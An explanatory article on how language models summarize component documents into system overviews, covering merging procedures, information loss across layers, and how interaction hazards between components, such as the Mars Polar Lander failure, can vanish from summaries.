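# Language models as summarizers of component explanations into system overviews

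## What a system overview built from component explanations is

A system overview is a single account of a whole system, assembled from component documents that each describe or assess one part. The parts can be machines in a plant, modules of a program, studies in a body of medical evidence or the inner parts of an AI model. Large language models, the AI systems behind chat assistants, can now draft such an overview by condensing the component documents. How reliable the draft is depends on what the model leaves out, adds or makes less precise.

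The operator of a water-treatment plant might hold 400 component documents, made up of manuals, inspection reports, repair notes and alarm settings. At an average of 2,500 tokens each, they total 1,000,000 tokens. A token is the unit in which a model handles text, roughly three quarters of an English word. A new shift manager wants one page on how the plant works and what could go wrong. Reading everything would take about 50 hours at 250 words a minute, and the manager would have forgotten much of the beginning by the end. Every repair also changes some of the documents, so somebody would have to keep rereading them.

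This problem is acute at nuclear plants, which produce more paperwork than anything except electricity, according to Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), which excerpts an *IEEE Spectrum* report. In 2026, the operators of nearly all 94 US reactors received an offer to bring AI into their plants, and most accepted. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes one product, NIVA, a virtual assistant that the company Atomic Canyon developed with industry bodies such as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. A competitor, Nuclearn, helps plants search their records to file paperwork or to find out how staff solved a similar problem before. This is mostly search, which is easier than writing an overview, because a search only has to find passages about the fault in question, while an overview also has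 to cover faults that nobody thought to ask about.

Anyone who wants to go further than search can use free software. Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) note in *BooookScore* that LangChain, a popular open-source library for building on language models, already offered both main procedures for condensing long sources.

### Merging, updating and reading in one pass

The procedures exist because a model has a context window, a maximum amount of text that it can take in at one call. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, worked at OpenAI with models that took 2,048 tokens, far less than a novel. Their answer was hierarchical merging, also called recursive summarization. They trained a model specially for it; Chang and colleagues describe a later version that needs only written instructions:

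1. Split the source into pieces that fit the context window.
2. Have the model summarize each piece separately.
3. Join consecutive summaries until they reach a length limit, and have the model summarize the joined text.
4. Repeat step 3 on the new summaries until one summary remains.

Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, set both the piece size and the merging limit at 8,000 tokens. With those settings and summaries of 800 tokens, the plant's 1,000,000 tokens make 125 pieces, hence 125 calls. The resulting summaries total 100,000 tokens. Ten of them fit into one merging call, so the second layer takes 13 calls and leaves 13 summaries, or 10,400 tokens. That is slightly too much for a single call, so the third layer takes two calls and the fourth takes one:

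125 + 13 + 2 + 1 = 141 calls, in four layers.

The count ignores the space that the instructions and output need. If only nine summaries fit into a merging call, the total rises to 142 calls, still in four layers. If 13 fit, three layers and 136 calls are enough. The operator might prefer one call per document, so that no call mixes the end of one manual with the start of another. That takes 445 calls (400 + 40 + 4 + 1), again in four layers.

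In every variant with four layers, a statement on the final page has passed through the model four times, and only the first call included the original text. How much is lost at each layer has to be measured. Even in the first layer, the model summarizes piece 90 without access to piece 3, which piece 90 may refer back to. Wu and colleagues therefore add as many earlier summaries from the same layer as fit in the context.

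Ou and Lapata instead select passages from the source text at each layer. They extract key sentences, search for passages that resemble the summary, or make the model cite passages as it writes. The selected passages either replace the intermediate summaries or accompany them as evidence.

Incremental updating avoids the layers. The model summarizes the first piece, then revises that summary as it reads each later piece in turn. Chang and colleagues found that a model doing this keeps adding material and seldom removes any, so they use a separate instruction to compress the running summary whenever it exceeds its length limit. For the plant this means 125 calls, plus up to 124 compressions. The model reads later pieces with context from earlier ones, but the treatment is very unequal, because a fact from the first piece has to survive 124 revisions and a fact from the last piece none. The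 order of the pieces is meaningful in a novel, but in a plant's archive it may only reflect how the documents were filed.

With a large enough context window, the model can take the whole source at once. *Evaluating Character Understanding of Large Language Models via Character Profiling* (2024) lists this option, "summarizing in one go", alongside the other two. Single-pass summarization needs only one call and has no intermediate steps where information could be lost. The plant's source would narrowly fail to fit in a window of 1,000,000 tokens, because the instructions and the answer also need space, but Ou and Lapata mention a reported window of 2,000,000 tokens for Google's Gemini.

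| Procedure, for 1,000,000 tokens | Model calls | Calls that a fact from the first piece must survive | Calls that a fact from the last piece must survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical merging | 141 | 4 | 4 |
| Incremental updating, without compressions | 125 | 125 | 1 |
| Single-pass summarization | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One call over a huge text may be much harder than one over a short text, so procedures can't be ranked by their number of calls alone. Hierarchical merging also produces a tree of summaries. Wu and colleagues note that a person with the whole tree can trace a fairly isolated fact in the final summary back to the original text. This gives the overview provenance, a record of which source passage supports each statement, though a sentence that blends thirty documents is harder to trace.

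### Trees and graphs of summaries

Some systems keep the intermediate summaries and search them when someone asks a question. They build on retrieval, which means selecting the passages most relevant to a question and giving the model only those.

*RAPTOR* (Sarthi, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024) cuts the source into leaves of about 100 tokens and computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. A clustering algorithm groups neighbouring leaves, and a leaf can belong to several groups. A model summarizes each group, and the process repeats on the summaries until no further grouping is possible. On average, a summary covers 6.7 items from the layer below and is 131 tokens long. The plant's archive would have about 10,000 leaves and about 1,500 summaries in the first summary layer alone, or more if many leaves belong to several groups.

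To answer a question, the system can descend the tree layer by layer, keeping the best matches at each level, or compare the question with every leaf and summary at once. Sarthi and colleagues adopted the second method, with a budget of 2,000 tokens, or about 20 items. The system groups text by meaning, which is useful for component documents because two notes about the same valve can end up in one summary even if they come from different folders. Hierarchical merging joins adjacent text instead.

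GraphRAG, from Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *From Local to Global*, is a Microsoft system that groups by named things and their connections:

1. Split the documents into pieces, 600 tokens long in the published tests.
2. Have a model list the entities in each piece (people, places, organizations; for a plant, presumably components) and the relationships between them, with short descriptions.
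3. Combine the lists into a graph, with entities as nodes and relationships as links.
4. Divide the graph into communities of closely linked entities, and divide those again into smaller ones.
5. Have the model summarize each community, from the smallest upward.
6. For a given question, draft partial answers from the community summaries, have the model score each for helpfulness, and combine the best into one answer.

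For a podcast archive of about 1,000,000 tokens, the first step produced 1,669 pieces. The graph had 8,564 nodes, and the number of community summaries ranged from 34 at the top level to 1,310 at the lowest. An operator could read the top level as an overview and go down a level where more detail seems necessary.

The space limits in the last two steps could leave important parts out of a plant overview. When a community's descriptions exceed the context window, GraphRAG adds those of the best-connected entities first. It then builds the final answer by adding partial answers in order of helpfulness until space runs out. A rarely mentioned part with few recorded links is the most likely to be dropped, and a neglected safety valve could easily be such a part.

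A more recent design, *SPD-RAG* (Akay, Kartal and colleagues, 2026), assigns each document its own agent, a model that searches only that document and reports its findings. Another model merges the reports in batches of up to 750,000 tokens. It can merge recursively if the reports exceed that limit, though one batch was always enough in the published tests. Larger context windows have thus removed layers, but the model that writes the final account still works from the reports, not the documents themselves.

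### Hallucination, omission and lost qualifiers

Suppose a technician at the water-treatment plant leaves this note: "Backup pump B restarted within 10 seconds in all three tests, with the water above 5 °C. Its check valve is worn and needs replacing before winter."

Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports the statements in a summary, and a hallucination is a statement that the source does not support. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, distinguish two forms. "Technicians have replaced the worn check valve" is an intrinsic hallucination, because it misuses material from the note. "The manufacturer rates pump B for winter use" is an extrinsic hallucination, because the note neither supports nor contradicts it. Paraphrases and sound inferences do not count as hallucinations.

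An extrinsic hallucination can be true. In a study by Maynez and colleagues, one model summarized a news article about a London mayoral election and added the year, 2016, which was correct but not in the article. Maynez and colleagues would accept such additions if they are true and improve the summary. For a plant, it seems safer to reject even true additions. No component document supports them, so the shift manager has no quick way to tell them from false ones.

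An omission is source content that a summary leaves out but needs for its purpose. "Backup pump B restarted within 10 seconds in all three tests, with the water above 5 °C" leaves out the worn valve. This is a serious omission in an overview of winter risks, but not an omission in a table of restart times. Every summary leaves things out, so counting omissions requires first deciding what the reader needed.

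A qualifier is wording that limits a claim, such as a condition, a population, an exception or a degree of certainty. The summary "Pump B restarts within 10 seconds, but its check valve needs replacing before winter" keeps both of the technician's points but drops two qualifiers, the number of tests and the water temperature. It presents three successes in mild water as a general property of the pump. Strictly speaking, this broader claim is also a hallucination, since the note does not support it. It deserves separate attention because a checker looking for invented facts can easily miss it, as the pump, the 10 seconds and the valve are all in the source.

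### Faithful sentences in a misleading overview

The summary that omits the valve contains no false statement, but a manager who relied on it in December could still make a bad decision. A summary can mislead in this way even if it copies every sentence word for word. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) sorts the faults of such copied summaries into five types. Four concern broken connections, where a word such as "it" or "that" points to the wrong thing or to nothing, or a linking word such as "but" joins the wrong sentences or lacks its other half. In one example, a news article explains that climbers leave trash on Mount Everest and continues, "That's why" an Indian army team plans to collect it. The summary dropped the trash and put "That's why" straight after a sentence about most climbers failing to reach the top, which falsely implied that the team was going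 because of those failures.

The fifth type covers summaries that the source fully supports but that leave a wrong impression through selection. An overview of 400 documents can easily describe 30 minor repairs in detail and mention one serious defect only in a subordinate clause, or put a reassuring test result from one pump next to the description of another. Checking each sentence against the source would not catch either problem.

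An overview can match its documents and still be wrong about the plant, because the documents themselves may be wrong or incomplete. If a contractor replaced a worn valve last week and nobody updated the note, a faithful overview will report a worn valve that is no longer there. A hallucinated sentence saying the valve had been replaced would then be true by luck. Documents can also contradict each other, or all be correct but fail to mention that two pumps share a power supply.

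Someone with the documents and enough time can determine whether the overview matches them, but finding out whether the documents are right and complete requires inspecting the plant. A better summarizer helps with errors and gaps in the documents only where the documents contain clues to them, such as a contradiction that it could point out in the overview instead of silently choosing one version.

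### Kinds of evidence

Research on these failures comes in several kinds, and they differ in which of the two questions they can address.

- Theory derives what repeated summarizing does to a fact under stated assumptions. It also covers interaction hazards, dangers that arise from how components combine although each works as specified. It can explain a failure but cannot give its frequency in a particular model.
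- In controlled experiments, researchers place a known fact or qualifier in the source and look for it in the output. This isolates causes well, usually on texts simpler than a real archive.
- Ratings by people, or by an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output), estimate how often ordinary summaries contain unsupported statements. Omissions are harder to rate, because the rater has to know the whole source to notice a gap.
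- Comparisons with expert work, for instance in medical reviews and hazard analysis, show whether a model reaches the conclusions that specialists reach. Specialists make mistakes too, so a disagreement does not by itself show that the model is wrong.
- Tests on software and on AI models can check an overview against the system itself, since developers can run a program or try to rebuild it from its description. They bear most directly on whether an overview is true of the system.

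Most published tests used models older than the strongest ones of December 2026. A failure rate from 2023 carries over to newer models only where the procedure or the documents caused the failures.

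## How much information survives repeated summarization

The overview of the water-treatment plant passes through the model four times, and a fact that one layer drops is gone for all later layers. Information theory has an exact statement of this, the data processing inequality. It concerns a chain X→Y→Z. Here X is the source, Y a first summary, and Z a second summary that a model writes from Y alone. Then

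I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The second summary (Z) cannot carry more information about the source (X) than the first summary (Y) did. This holds for every way of writing Z, including random ones, on the sole condition that Z is independent of X given Y. The arrows represent this condition, which Polyanskiy and Wu (2015) state in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*.

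Suppose half of the plant's check valves are worn, so learning whether any one valve is worn provides one bit of information. If the first summary gives no clue about the valve on pump B, it contains zero bits about that valve's condition. A second model that labels the valve worn based on that summary is guessing, and a much more capable model would be no more accurate.

Polyanskiy and Wu also survey stronger versions of the data processing inequality, in which each noisy step keeps at most a fixed fraction of the information. For a step that flips a yes-or-no fact with probability p, that fraction is (1−2p)². If each layer confuses "worn" with "sound" in 10% of cases, the fraction is 0.64. The first summary then carries 0.53 bits about the valve, while the fourth carries 0.12 bits and is wrong about the valve 30% of the time. Omissions at the same rate do much less damage. If each layer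 leaves the valve out in 10% of cases but never misreports it, 0.9⁴ = 0.66 bits survive four layers on average, and a reader who finds no mention of the valve knows to check it.

The model also has to choose what to drop before anyone asks a question. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) applies the inequality to the stored memories of AI systems, and lists details that later questions often need, such as exact values, units, negations and rejected options. A good summary normally leaves most of these out. The writer of a plant overview has the same problem, because they can't know which valve will matter later.

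### When a later step can see the source again

If the model that writes Z can reopen the original documents, Z no longer depends on X only through Y. The inequality then doesn't determine how the two summaries compare, and the information in Z is limited only by what the source contains.

*ConCise* (2026), a method for answering questions over several rounds of search, shows how easily the condition can fail. Its analysis considers a running summary that a model rewrites after each round, which is incremental updating. If Sₖ is the summary after round k and Fₖ the facts found in that round, then after any later round t

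I(Sₜ;Fₖ) ≤ … ≤ I(Sₖ;Fₖ).

Unless later searches turn up the same facts again, old facts can only fade. Plant archives contain a lot of repetition, so if a repair note in piece 90 mentions the valve from piece 3, the running summary can regain it. Facts that appear in only one document are most at risk. *ConCise* keeps each round's conclusions word for word and appends new ones, which protects the conclusions the model has written down but not the facts it left out of them.

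Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured how much access to the source can matter. They had 21 open-weight models, with 1 to 24 billion parameters, solve mathematics problems through chains of three or four calls. Each later call received either the previous call's output alone or that output and the original problem. The largest difference in their main tests was for gemma-3-12B, which solved 15.0% of the problems without the original and 55.5% with it. A single call solved 79.5%. On another set of problems, adding a placebo with nearly all the words blanked out recovered none of the lost accuracy, so the extra length did not explain the gain. Mathematics problems are a harsh test because one lost number ruins the answer, but some numbers in a plant overview are just as critical.

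### Why a shorter text can still help

The data processing inequality assumes a reader with unlimited time and skill. For such a reader, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, an encrypted message contains as much information as its plain text, although hardly anyone can use it. They define a measure of information that depends on what the reader can compute, and show that processing can increase it. Decrypting a message increases it, and summarizing 400 documents for a manager who has an hour may do the same.

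Models also have a limited ability to use the information in their context. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) argues that one model with the full context should outperform several models passing messages, as long as it uses that context well. If it uses a long context poorly, the several models may recover more information, though never more than the full context contains.

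Experiments with *ConCise* compared its short notes with the full history, using GPT-5, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek V3.2 on two sets of questions. The notes cut the input in the fourth round by 65% on average. With a simple prompting method, accuracy rose by 8 to 19 percentage points for Qwen and DeepSeek, which had scored low with the full history. It fell by 1.3 and 4.5 points for GPT-5, which had scored much higher with the full history. With a second method, which used a search procedure trained by reinforcement learning, accuracy fell by about one point on average. These results suggest that condensed input helps stronger models less and may reduce their accuracy, but twelve comparisons are weak evidence for a general pattern.

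### Rate and distortion

A summary has to lose some information, so it is useful to measure how much it loses at a given length. Rate-distortion theory, originally about compressing signals, describes the smallest amount of data (the rate) that keeps the error (the distortion) below a given level. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization* (2025) defines a rate-distortion function for summaries and proves that it is a lower bound for any summarizer. Using this in practice requires choosing a measure of error, and *Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory* (2025) proposed the percentage of questions about the document that the summary leaves unanswered.

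*Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (Gong, Sur and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of a document's information a summary keeps. It represents the document as a hierarchy of statements, from its main thesis down to details, and attaches questions to each statement. The rate is the number of words in the summary. If a level of the hierarchy has N questions and the summary answers k of them, the distortion at that level is N − k.

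The ideal curve assumes that a summary includes the shortest statements first. With statements of 6, 8, 11 and 20 words, a summary needs 14 words to answer two of the four questions and 45 to answer all of them. This is a slightly odd ideal because a good writer could beat it by covering two statements in one sentence that uses fewer words than the two separately. Questions on the same level also count equally, so a six-word remark about the paint on pump B is included before an 11-word warning about its valve.

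The test used 300 passages from QuALITY, a set of English texts averaging about 5,000 tokens. GPT-5.2 built the hierarchies and wrote multiple-choice questions. Various models then summarized the passages at increasing lengths, and GPT-4.1-mini tried to answer the questions from the summaries alone. Below 300 words, small models such as gpt-5-nano and GPT-4.1-mini did about as well as larger ones. Above 500 words, the small models' distortion stayed high despite the extra length. In some cases it even rose, meaning that GPT-4.1-mini answered fewer questions correctly from longer summaries. Gong and colleagues suggest that contradictions or hallucinations in the longer summaries may have caused GPT-4.1-mini to answer incorrectly. The small models also tended to miss the longer target lengths.

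The plant's 800-token intermediate summaries are about 600 words long, within the range of lengths where the choice of model mattered. But every summary in the test came directly from the source, so these curves describe at best the first layer of merging. Correct guesses on the multiple-choice questions also make every summary look somewhat better than it is.

### Measuring the information in bits

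Researchers can also estimate mutual information directly. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) paired a small "compressor" model with a "predictor" that was usually larger. The compressor read a document and a question and wrote a short summary, and the predictor answered from the summary alone. The compressors came mainly from the Llama-3, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-3 families, all well behind the models of December 2026.

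The estimator divides a summary's probability given its own document by its average probability over all N documents in the set, then takes the logarithm. "The patient received treatment" is about equally probable for every patient, so it scores near zero. A summary that could only belong to one patient gets the maximum score, log N.

That ceiling is low. For 20 patient histories, it would be 4.3 bits, which is only enough to identify the patient. The largest Qwen and Gemma compressors reached the ceiling on a set of clinical records, and compressors with only 3 billion parameters reached it on financial filings. Once a compressor reaches the ceiling, the score cannot distinguish a summary that includes every dose from one that only identifies the patient. The score can be used to detect vague summaries, but probably not summaries that omit a single component, such as a valve.

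The accuracy of the answers is more informative. On the clinical records, replacing the smallest Qwen compressor with one of 7 billion parameters improved accuracy by 60%, and the larger compressor's summaries were much shorter. Enlarging the predictor from 70 to 405 billion parameters improved accuracy by only 12%. One would expect this from the inequality, since no predictor can recover what the compressor dropped. Predictors given summaries from compressors of 7 to 8 billion parameters were even 4 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o given the full records, another case of condensed text helping a limited reader.

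In 36% of the compressors' errors, the summary contained a wrong answer. In 33% it contained no answer, and in 30% it lacked details that the answer needed. Nearly two thirds of the errors were therefore omissions, even though the compressors were given the question, which the writer of an overview usually doesn't have.

### A model of retention in trees of summaries

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) gives a formula for how losses build up over several layers. The formula describes a tree of AI agents that report upward, but it fits hierarchical merging just as well.

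N findings start at the bottom of the tree. Each summarizing step receives b inputs and passes any given finding on with probability r(b), its retention rate. A finding reaches the final summary only if it survives every step on the way, so its chance is the product of the retention rates along its path. Adding up these chances over all findings gives the yield, the expected number of findings in the final summary:

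Y = Σ r(b₁) · r(b₂) · … · r(bₖ).

The first case is r(b) = 1/b, where ten inputs must fit in the space of one. A step at the bottom with b findings passes on b × 1/b = 1 finding on average. Each step above receives b inputs that average one finding each, so it does the same. Every tree therefore delivers one finding on average, whatever its shape and however many findings it started with.

A more realistic assumption is r(b) = C·b^(−δ). C is the chance that a lone item survives a step, and δ describes how quickly crowding reduces that chance. In an even tree with k layers, N = b^k. Each finding then survives with probability (C·b^(−δ))^k = C^k·N^(−δ), and N findings yield

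Y = C^k · N^(1−δ).

The number of layers appears only in C^k, and C cannot exceed 1, so extra layers never increase the yield. With smaller batches, each finding is more likely to survive a given layer but has to survive more layers, and the penalties for batch size still multiply to N^(−δ). If a summarizer keeps practically everything up to some batch size, the formula does not apply in that range, and layers with batches of that size lose almost nothing.

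### Where the constants come from

Rong He measured C and δ on recordings of 600 research tasks, in which an agent searched the web, received about ten results per search, and opened some of them.

The simplest way to estimate δ is to compare whole recordings. An agent that found four times as many sources opened only 2.3 times as many. Harder questions might explain part of this, so Rong He also followed 98,768 individual sources and compared only those with a similar number of remaining opportunities to be opened. Among sources with roughly 6 to 12 opportunities left, the agent opened 11.5% of those that arrived when the context held 5 to 15 sources, and 3.0% of those that arrived when it held more than 250. The fit gives δ = 0.34 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.38).

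The data for C come from 16,082 search steps. A result counted as kept if the agent mentioned its address or distinctive words from its title in the next turn. In 550 of these steps, the search returned a single result, and the agent kept it 57.1% of the time, so C = 0.571.

A third constant, μ, is the probability that one agent briefs another without the work going off-target. From 1,012 annotated recordings of multi-agent systems, Rong He estimates that μ = 0.939, so about one brief in sixteen fails. This estimate rests almost entirely on one of the five agent frameworks in the data. With k layers there are k − 1 briefs, so the yield becomes C^k·μ^(k−1)·N^(1−δ).

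For N = 100, N^0.66 is 20.9. One layer leaves about 12 findings (0.571 × 20.9), and two layers leave about 6 (0.571² × 0.939 × 20.9). The 0.939 is μ, which arguably drops out in hierarchical merging because every call gets the same fixed instructions. Without μ, two layers leave about 7 findings, and four layers, as in the plant example, would leave about 2.

### How far to trust the model

These numbers look too pessimistic for component documents. Search results are often irrelevant or duplicates, and ignoring those is right, but the measurement of C counts them as lost. Rong He acknowledges this. The same problem probably affects δ, because an agent that already has 250 sources needs another one less. A summarizer told to keep every safety defect should do better than 57% on a single item.

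The formula also fits its own data poorly. In single search steps with 5 to 41 results, the agent kept about a third of them regardless of the number. The formula predicts 26% for 10 results and 16% for 41, while the measured rates were 35% and 33%. Rong He uses the steeper δ because most of the decline happened later, as the context filled up. This combines two definitions of survival, since C is based on whether the agent mentions a result in the next turn and δ on whether it ever opens the result. If a step kept one third of any batch, 100 findings would yield 33 with one layer and 11 with two. Two layers would still keep fewer findings than one, but the formula's absolute numbers can easily be off by a factor of two or three.

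Another assumption is that findings survive independently of one another. Summarizers drop related findings together, which changes the chance that two particular findings both survive but not the average number that survive. Independence between layers has more effect on the share of findings that survive. Suppose half the findings are prominent and survive each layer with probability 0.9, while the other half are obscure and survive with probability 0.2. The average is 0.55, and if every finding survived at that rate, 9% would remain after four layers. With the two separate rates, 33% remain, almost all of them prominent. Only about one in 600 of the obscure findings survives, and a worn valve mentioned in a subordinate clause may well be an obscure finding.

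In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) put 20 unusual project decisions, such as a limit of 7 retries when the default is 3, into a long conversation. They had a model summarize the conversation, added more work, and summarized again. After one, two and three rounds, 91%, 62% and 46% of the decisions survived intact. The three rounds therefore kept 91%, 68% and 74% of the decisions that reached them, all well above 0.571. The first round lost the smallest share, even though it shrank the text to a ninth of its length and each later round only roughly halved it. This is probably because the first round could remove chatter, while the later rounds had mostly decisions left to remove.

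Zahn and Chana are promoting a rival way of storing facts, and some of their figures are hard to believe. In another test, a 3,000-character summary of 2,000 drug measurements was enough to answer 40% of 20 sampled questions. If that sample were typical, the summary would have held 800 measurements in fewer than four characters each.

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) tested newer models, including OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol. Eight agents in turn played a small text game with hidden rules, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. When a gpt-6.1-sol note stated a rule correctly, the next note also stated it correctly in 89% of cases. At that rate, 63% of correctly stated rules would survive four steps, compared with 11% at C = 0.571. This is a favourable case, since the notes covered only five to eight rules and each agent could confirm them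 in play.

The chain still did badly. On the ten games with the largest losses for gpt-6.1-sol, the later agents in the chain scored 1.65 out of 5, while a single agent that remembered everything scored 4.24. Changing agents did not measurably lower the score. Condensing the full record once lowered it by 0.82 points, and writing each note from the previous note lowered it by another 1.82. Liu attributes this to rules that take several games to work out. When an observation from one game means little by itself, the agent leaves it out of the note, and no later agent can combine it with its own observations. The retention model does not account for this kind of loss because it only counts findings that somebody has already made. Similarly, if five inspection reports each mention a slightly slow restart, their summaries could each omit it, and the evidence of a developing fault would be lost.

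### What extra layers protect against

Rong He does see a use for layers, which is to keep errors out of the final context. An error in a lower agent's context can disappear when that agent finishes, but an error in the final agent's context stays for the rest of the task. Suppose each input is wrong with probability ε. With one layer the final agent takes in all N inputs and stays free of errors with probability (1−ε)^N. With k layers it takes in only N^(1/k) inputs. For 100 findings and ε = 2%:

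| Layers | Findings that reach the final summary | Chance of an error-free final context | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 | 13% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 82% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 91% | 3.1 |

By this measure, two layers are best, and the best number rises slowly, to three for 10,000 findings and four for 1,000,000. The cost of one long session grows faster than the number of findings, so for the same money, two layers preserve more findings than one when there are about 400 or more. A source that exceeds the context window needs more than one layer.

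The protection is probably much weaker than the table suggests. The formula counts a single wrong item as total failure, which Rong He concedes is too harsh for a long context. It also gives a summary of ten documents the same 2% chance of being wrong as one document, although the summary can inherit a mistake from any of the ten. Layers of summaries protect against mistakes only if summarizing removes false statements more readily than true ones, and the recordings do not establish whether it does.

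## Why summaries of components can miss hazards between them

A retention rate describes the survival of one fact, but an interaction hazard depends on at least two, usually in different documents. This makes interaction hazards harder to preserve than ordinary defects, even for a careful summarizer:

1. An interaction hazard follows from two or more facts, and no single component document contains them all.
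2. Whether one of these facts matters therefore depends on a document that the model summarizing it has not read.
3. The model has no particular reason to keep the fact, and a summary has to drop most things.
4. Once the fact is gone, no later step can recover it from the summaries alone, by the data processing inequality.

A worn valve is easier, because "worn" is a bad sign whatever the other documents contain. The opposite extreme resembles the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter, a NASA probe, in 1999. As Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, recounts, a file used to calculate its path gave thruster data in English units instead of metric ones. Suppose two teams each choose one of the two systems by a coin toss. Let A and B be their choices, and H whether the choices clash. Then

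I(H;A) = I(H;B) = 0 bits, but I(H;A,B) = 1 bit.

The clash is visible only when the two choices are compared. A summarizer that ranked facts by how much danger each one indicates would put both at the bottom. In real cases, one fact alone usually gives some hint. The orbiter's data was supposed to be in metric units, for example, so a careful reader could have noticed a note mentioning English units.

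### A payment charged twice

Suppose an online shop takes payments through two services, each with its own note.

| | Note | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Service A | "Sends each payment request to service B. If no reply arrives within 2 seconds, sends the same request once more, so that a lost message does not hold up the order." | "Service A requests payment and tries again if it gets no reply." |
| Service B | "Charges the card for each request, then replies. This normally takes 0.3 seconds, but can take 5 seconds under load. Does not recognize duplicate requests." | "Service B charges the card and normally replies in well under a second." |

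A model merging the two summaries might write: "Payments run through two services. Service A requests each payment and tries again if it gets no reply. Service B charges the card and normally replies in well under a second."

On a busy day, service A sends a request, gets no reply after 2 seconds and sends it again. Service B, still working on the original request, charges the card after 5 seconds, then charges it again for the duplicate. The customer pays twice even though both services work as their notes describe and the notes support every sentence of the overview.

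The person summarizing service A's note can't tell whether the 2 seconds matter, because that depends on how quickly service B replies and whether it recognizes duplicates, and both facts are in the other note. If service B always replied within 1 second, only a lost reply could cause a double charge, and if it recognized duplicates, resending would be harmless.

An experienced programmer might still be suspicious of "tries again", because double charging is a well-known problem. A current language model's training covers it too, so the model might keep the sentence about duplicates. This is the weakest point of the argument, because step 3 is about what a model can judge from one document, while models also have general knowledge of how systems fail. That knowledge is less useful for a quirk of one plant. It also can't replace the missing fact, since a model with only the overview would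 have to give the same warning about a shop whose service B does recognize duplicates.

### The chance that both facts arrive

If a summarizer keeps each of two facts with probability p, independently of the other, it keeps both with probability p². For p = 0.8 that is 64%, and for three facts, as in the payment example, it is 51%. These figures assume independence, which is a convenient guess. If the summarizer keeps either all numbers or none, it can keep both facts up to 80% of the time. If including one fact leaves less room for the other, it can keep both as little as 60% of the time.

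The summaries only have to keep the relevant facts until those facts reach the same model call. If the model identifies the hazard, it can include it in its summary, and the remaining layers are much more likely to keep "customers can be charged twice" than "2 seconds".

In hierarchical merging, it therefore matters where two documents meet. The water-treatment plant's 125 pieces form 7,750 pairs. With the merging tree of 141 calls and a retention rate of r per call, the chances are:

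| Layer where the two pieces meet | Share of pairs | Both facts arrive, r = 0.9 | Both facts arrive, r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 81% | 49% |
| 3 | 61% | 66% | 24% |
| 4 | 32% | 53% | 12% |
| Average | | 63% | 22% |

When a language model summarizes notes in pieces, it processes the facts in each piece together before omitting any, so it helps to put notes on connected components next to each other. This has limits, because a control system may be connected to fifty other components, and its notes can't be next to all of theirs.

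With incremental updating, the summary must keep only the earlier fact, but must keep it through every call until the model reads the later one. Two randomly chosen pieces of the plant's archive are 42 calls apart on average. If each call keeps a fact with probability 0.99, the fact has a 66% chance of remaining after 42 calls. If that probability is 0.9, the chance is 1%.

A model could instead compare the documents directly, without summarizing them. One hundred components form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. At 2,500 tokens per document, checking every pair means reading about 25 million tokens, 99 times the length of the source, and checking every triple means reading 1.2 billion. If the model wrongly flagged 2% of harmless pairs, someone would have to deal with about 100 false alarms. Most components never affect each other, so checking only a list of known connections would greatly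 reduce the work. But such a list can easily omit connections that nobody designed, such as the one between two pumps in the same room that would flood together.

### Mars Polar Lander

Engineers had this problem long before language models. NASA lost contact with its Mars Polar Lander when it reached Mars on 3 December 1999. In the *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space 2 Missions* (2000), a Jet Propulsion Laboratory review board concluded that the most probable cause was that the descent engines shut down too early. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the board inferred this from tests and the code, but it had little doubt.

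Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect the ground. The software read the sensors 100 times a second and treated two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. But the sensors could give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, while the lander was still on its parachute. Any false signal of 20 milliseconds or more was certain to produce two positive readings, and many in the tests were that long.

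The software stored this false touchdown but did not act on it until the radar detected an altitude of 40 metres. It then checked whether any sensor was stuck. The false signal had ended by then, so the sensor passed the check. But the false touchdown was still stored, so the software would have cut the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4.

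To prevent this, the system requirements stated that use of the sensor data "shall not begin until 12 meters above the surface", a height that engineers later changed to 40 metres. The sentence did not mention false signals. JPL found that the software specification included every other requirement on touchdown sensing but omitted this one. That may be why the programmers saw no need to clear the stored touchdown signal, and it contributed to the failure to test for the problem.

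The other half of the hazard was in a different group's results. A leg test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signal, but nobody recognized its importance. Engineers did not consider the signal when they reviewed the touchdown code on 30 June, and the engineer responsible for the sensors was absent. JPL thinks that even a systems engineer who knew of the signal might have assumed that the altitude rule handled it.

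The loss of Mars Polar Lander fits the local-relevance argument well. A false signal lasting a few hundredths of a second is unremarkable in a test report on legs that unfolded correctly. The altitude rule may have looked dispensable to someone who didn't know about the signal. Leveson studied five spacecraft accidents and concluded that in most cases the components met their specifications but behaved disastrously in combination. Whether the lander's parts worked as designed depends on which document one takes as the design. JPL describes the software as improperly implemented, but it arguably followed its own specification, which omitted a sentence from the system requirements.

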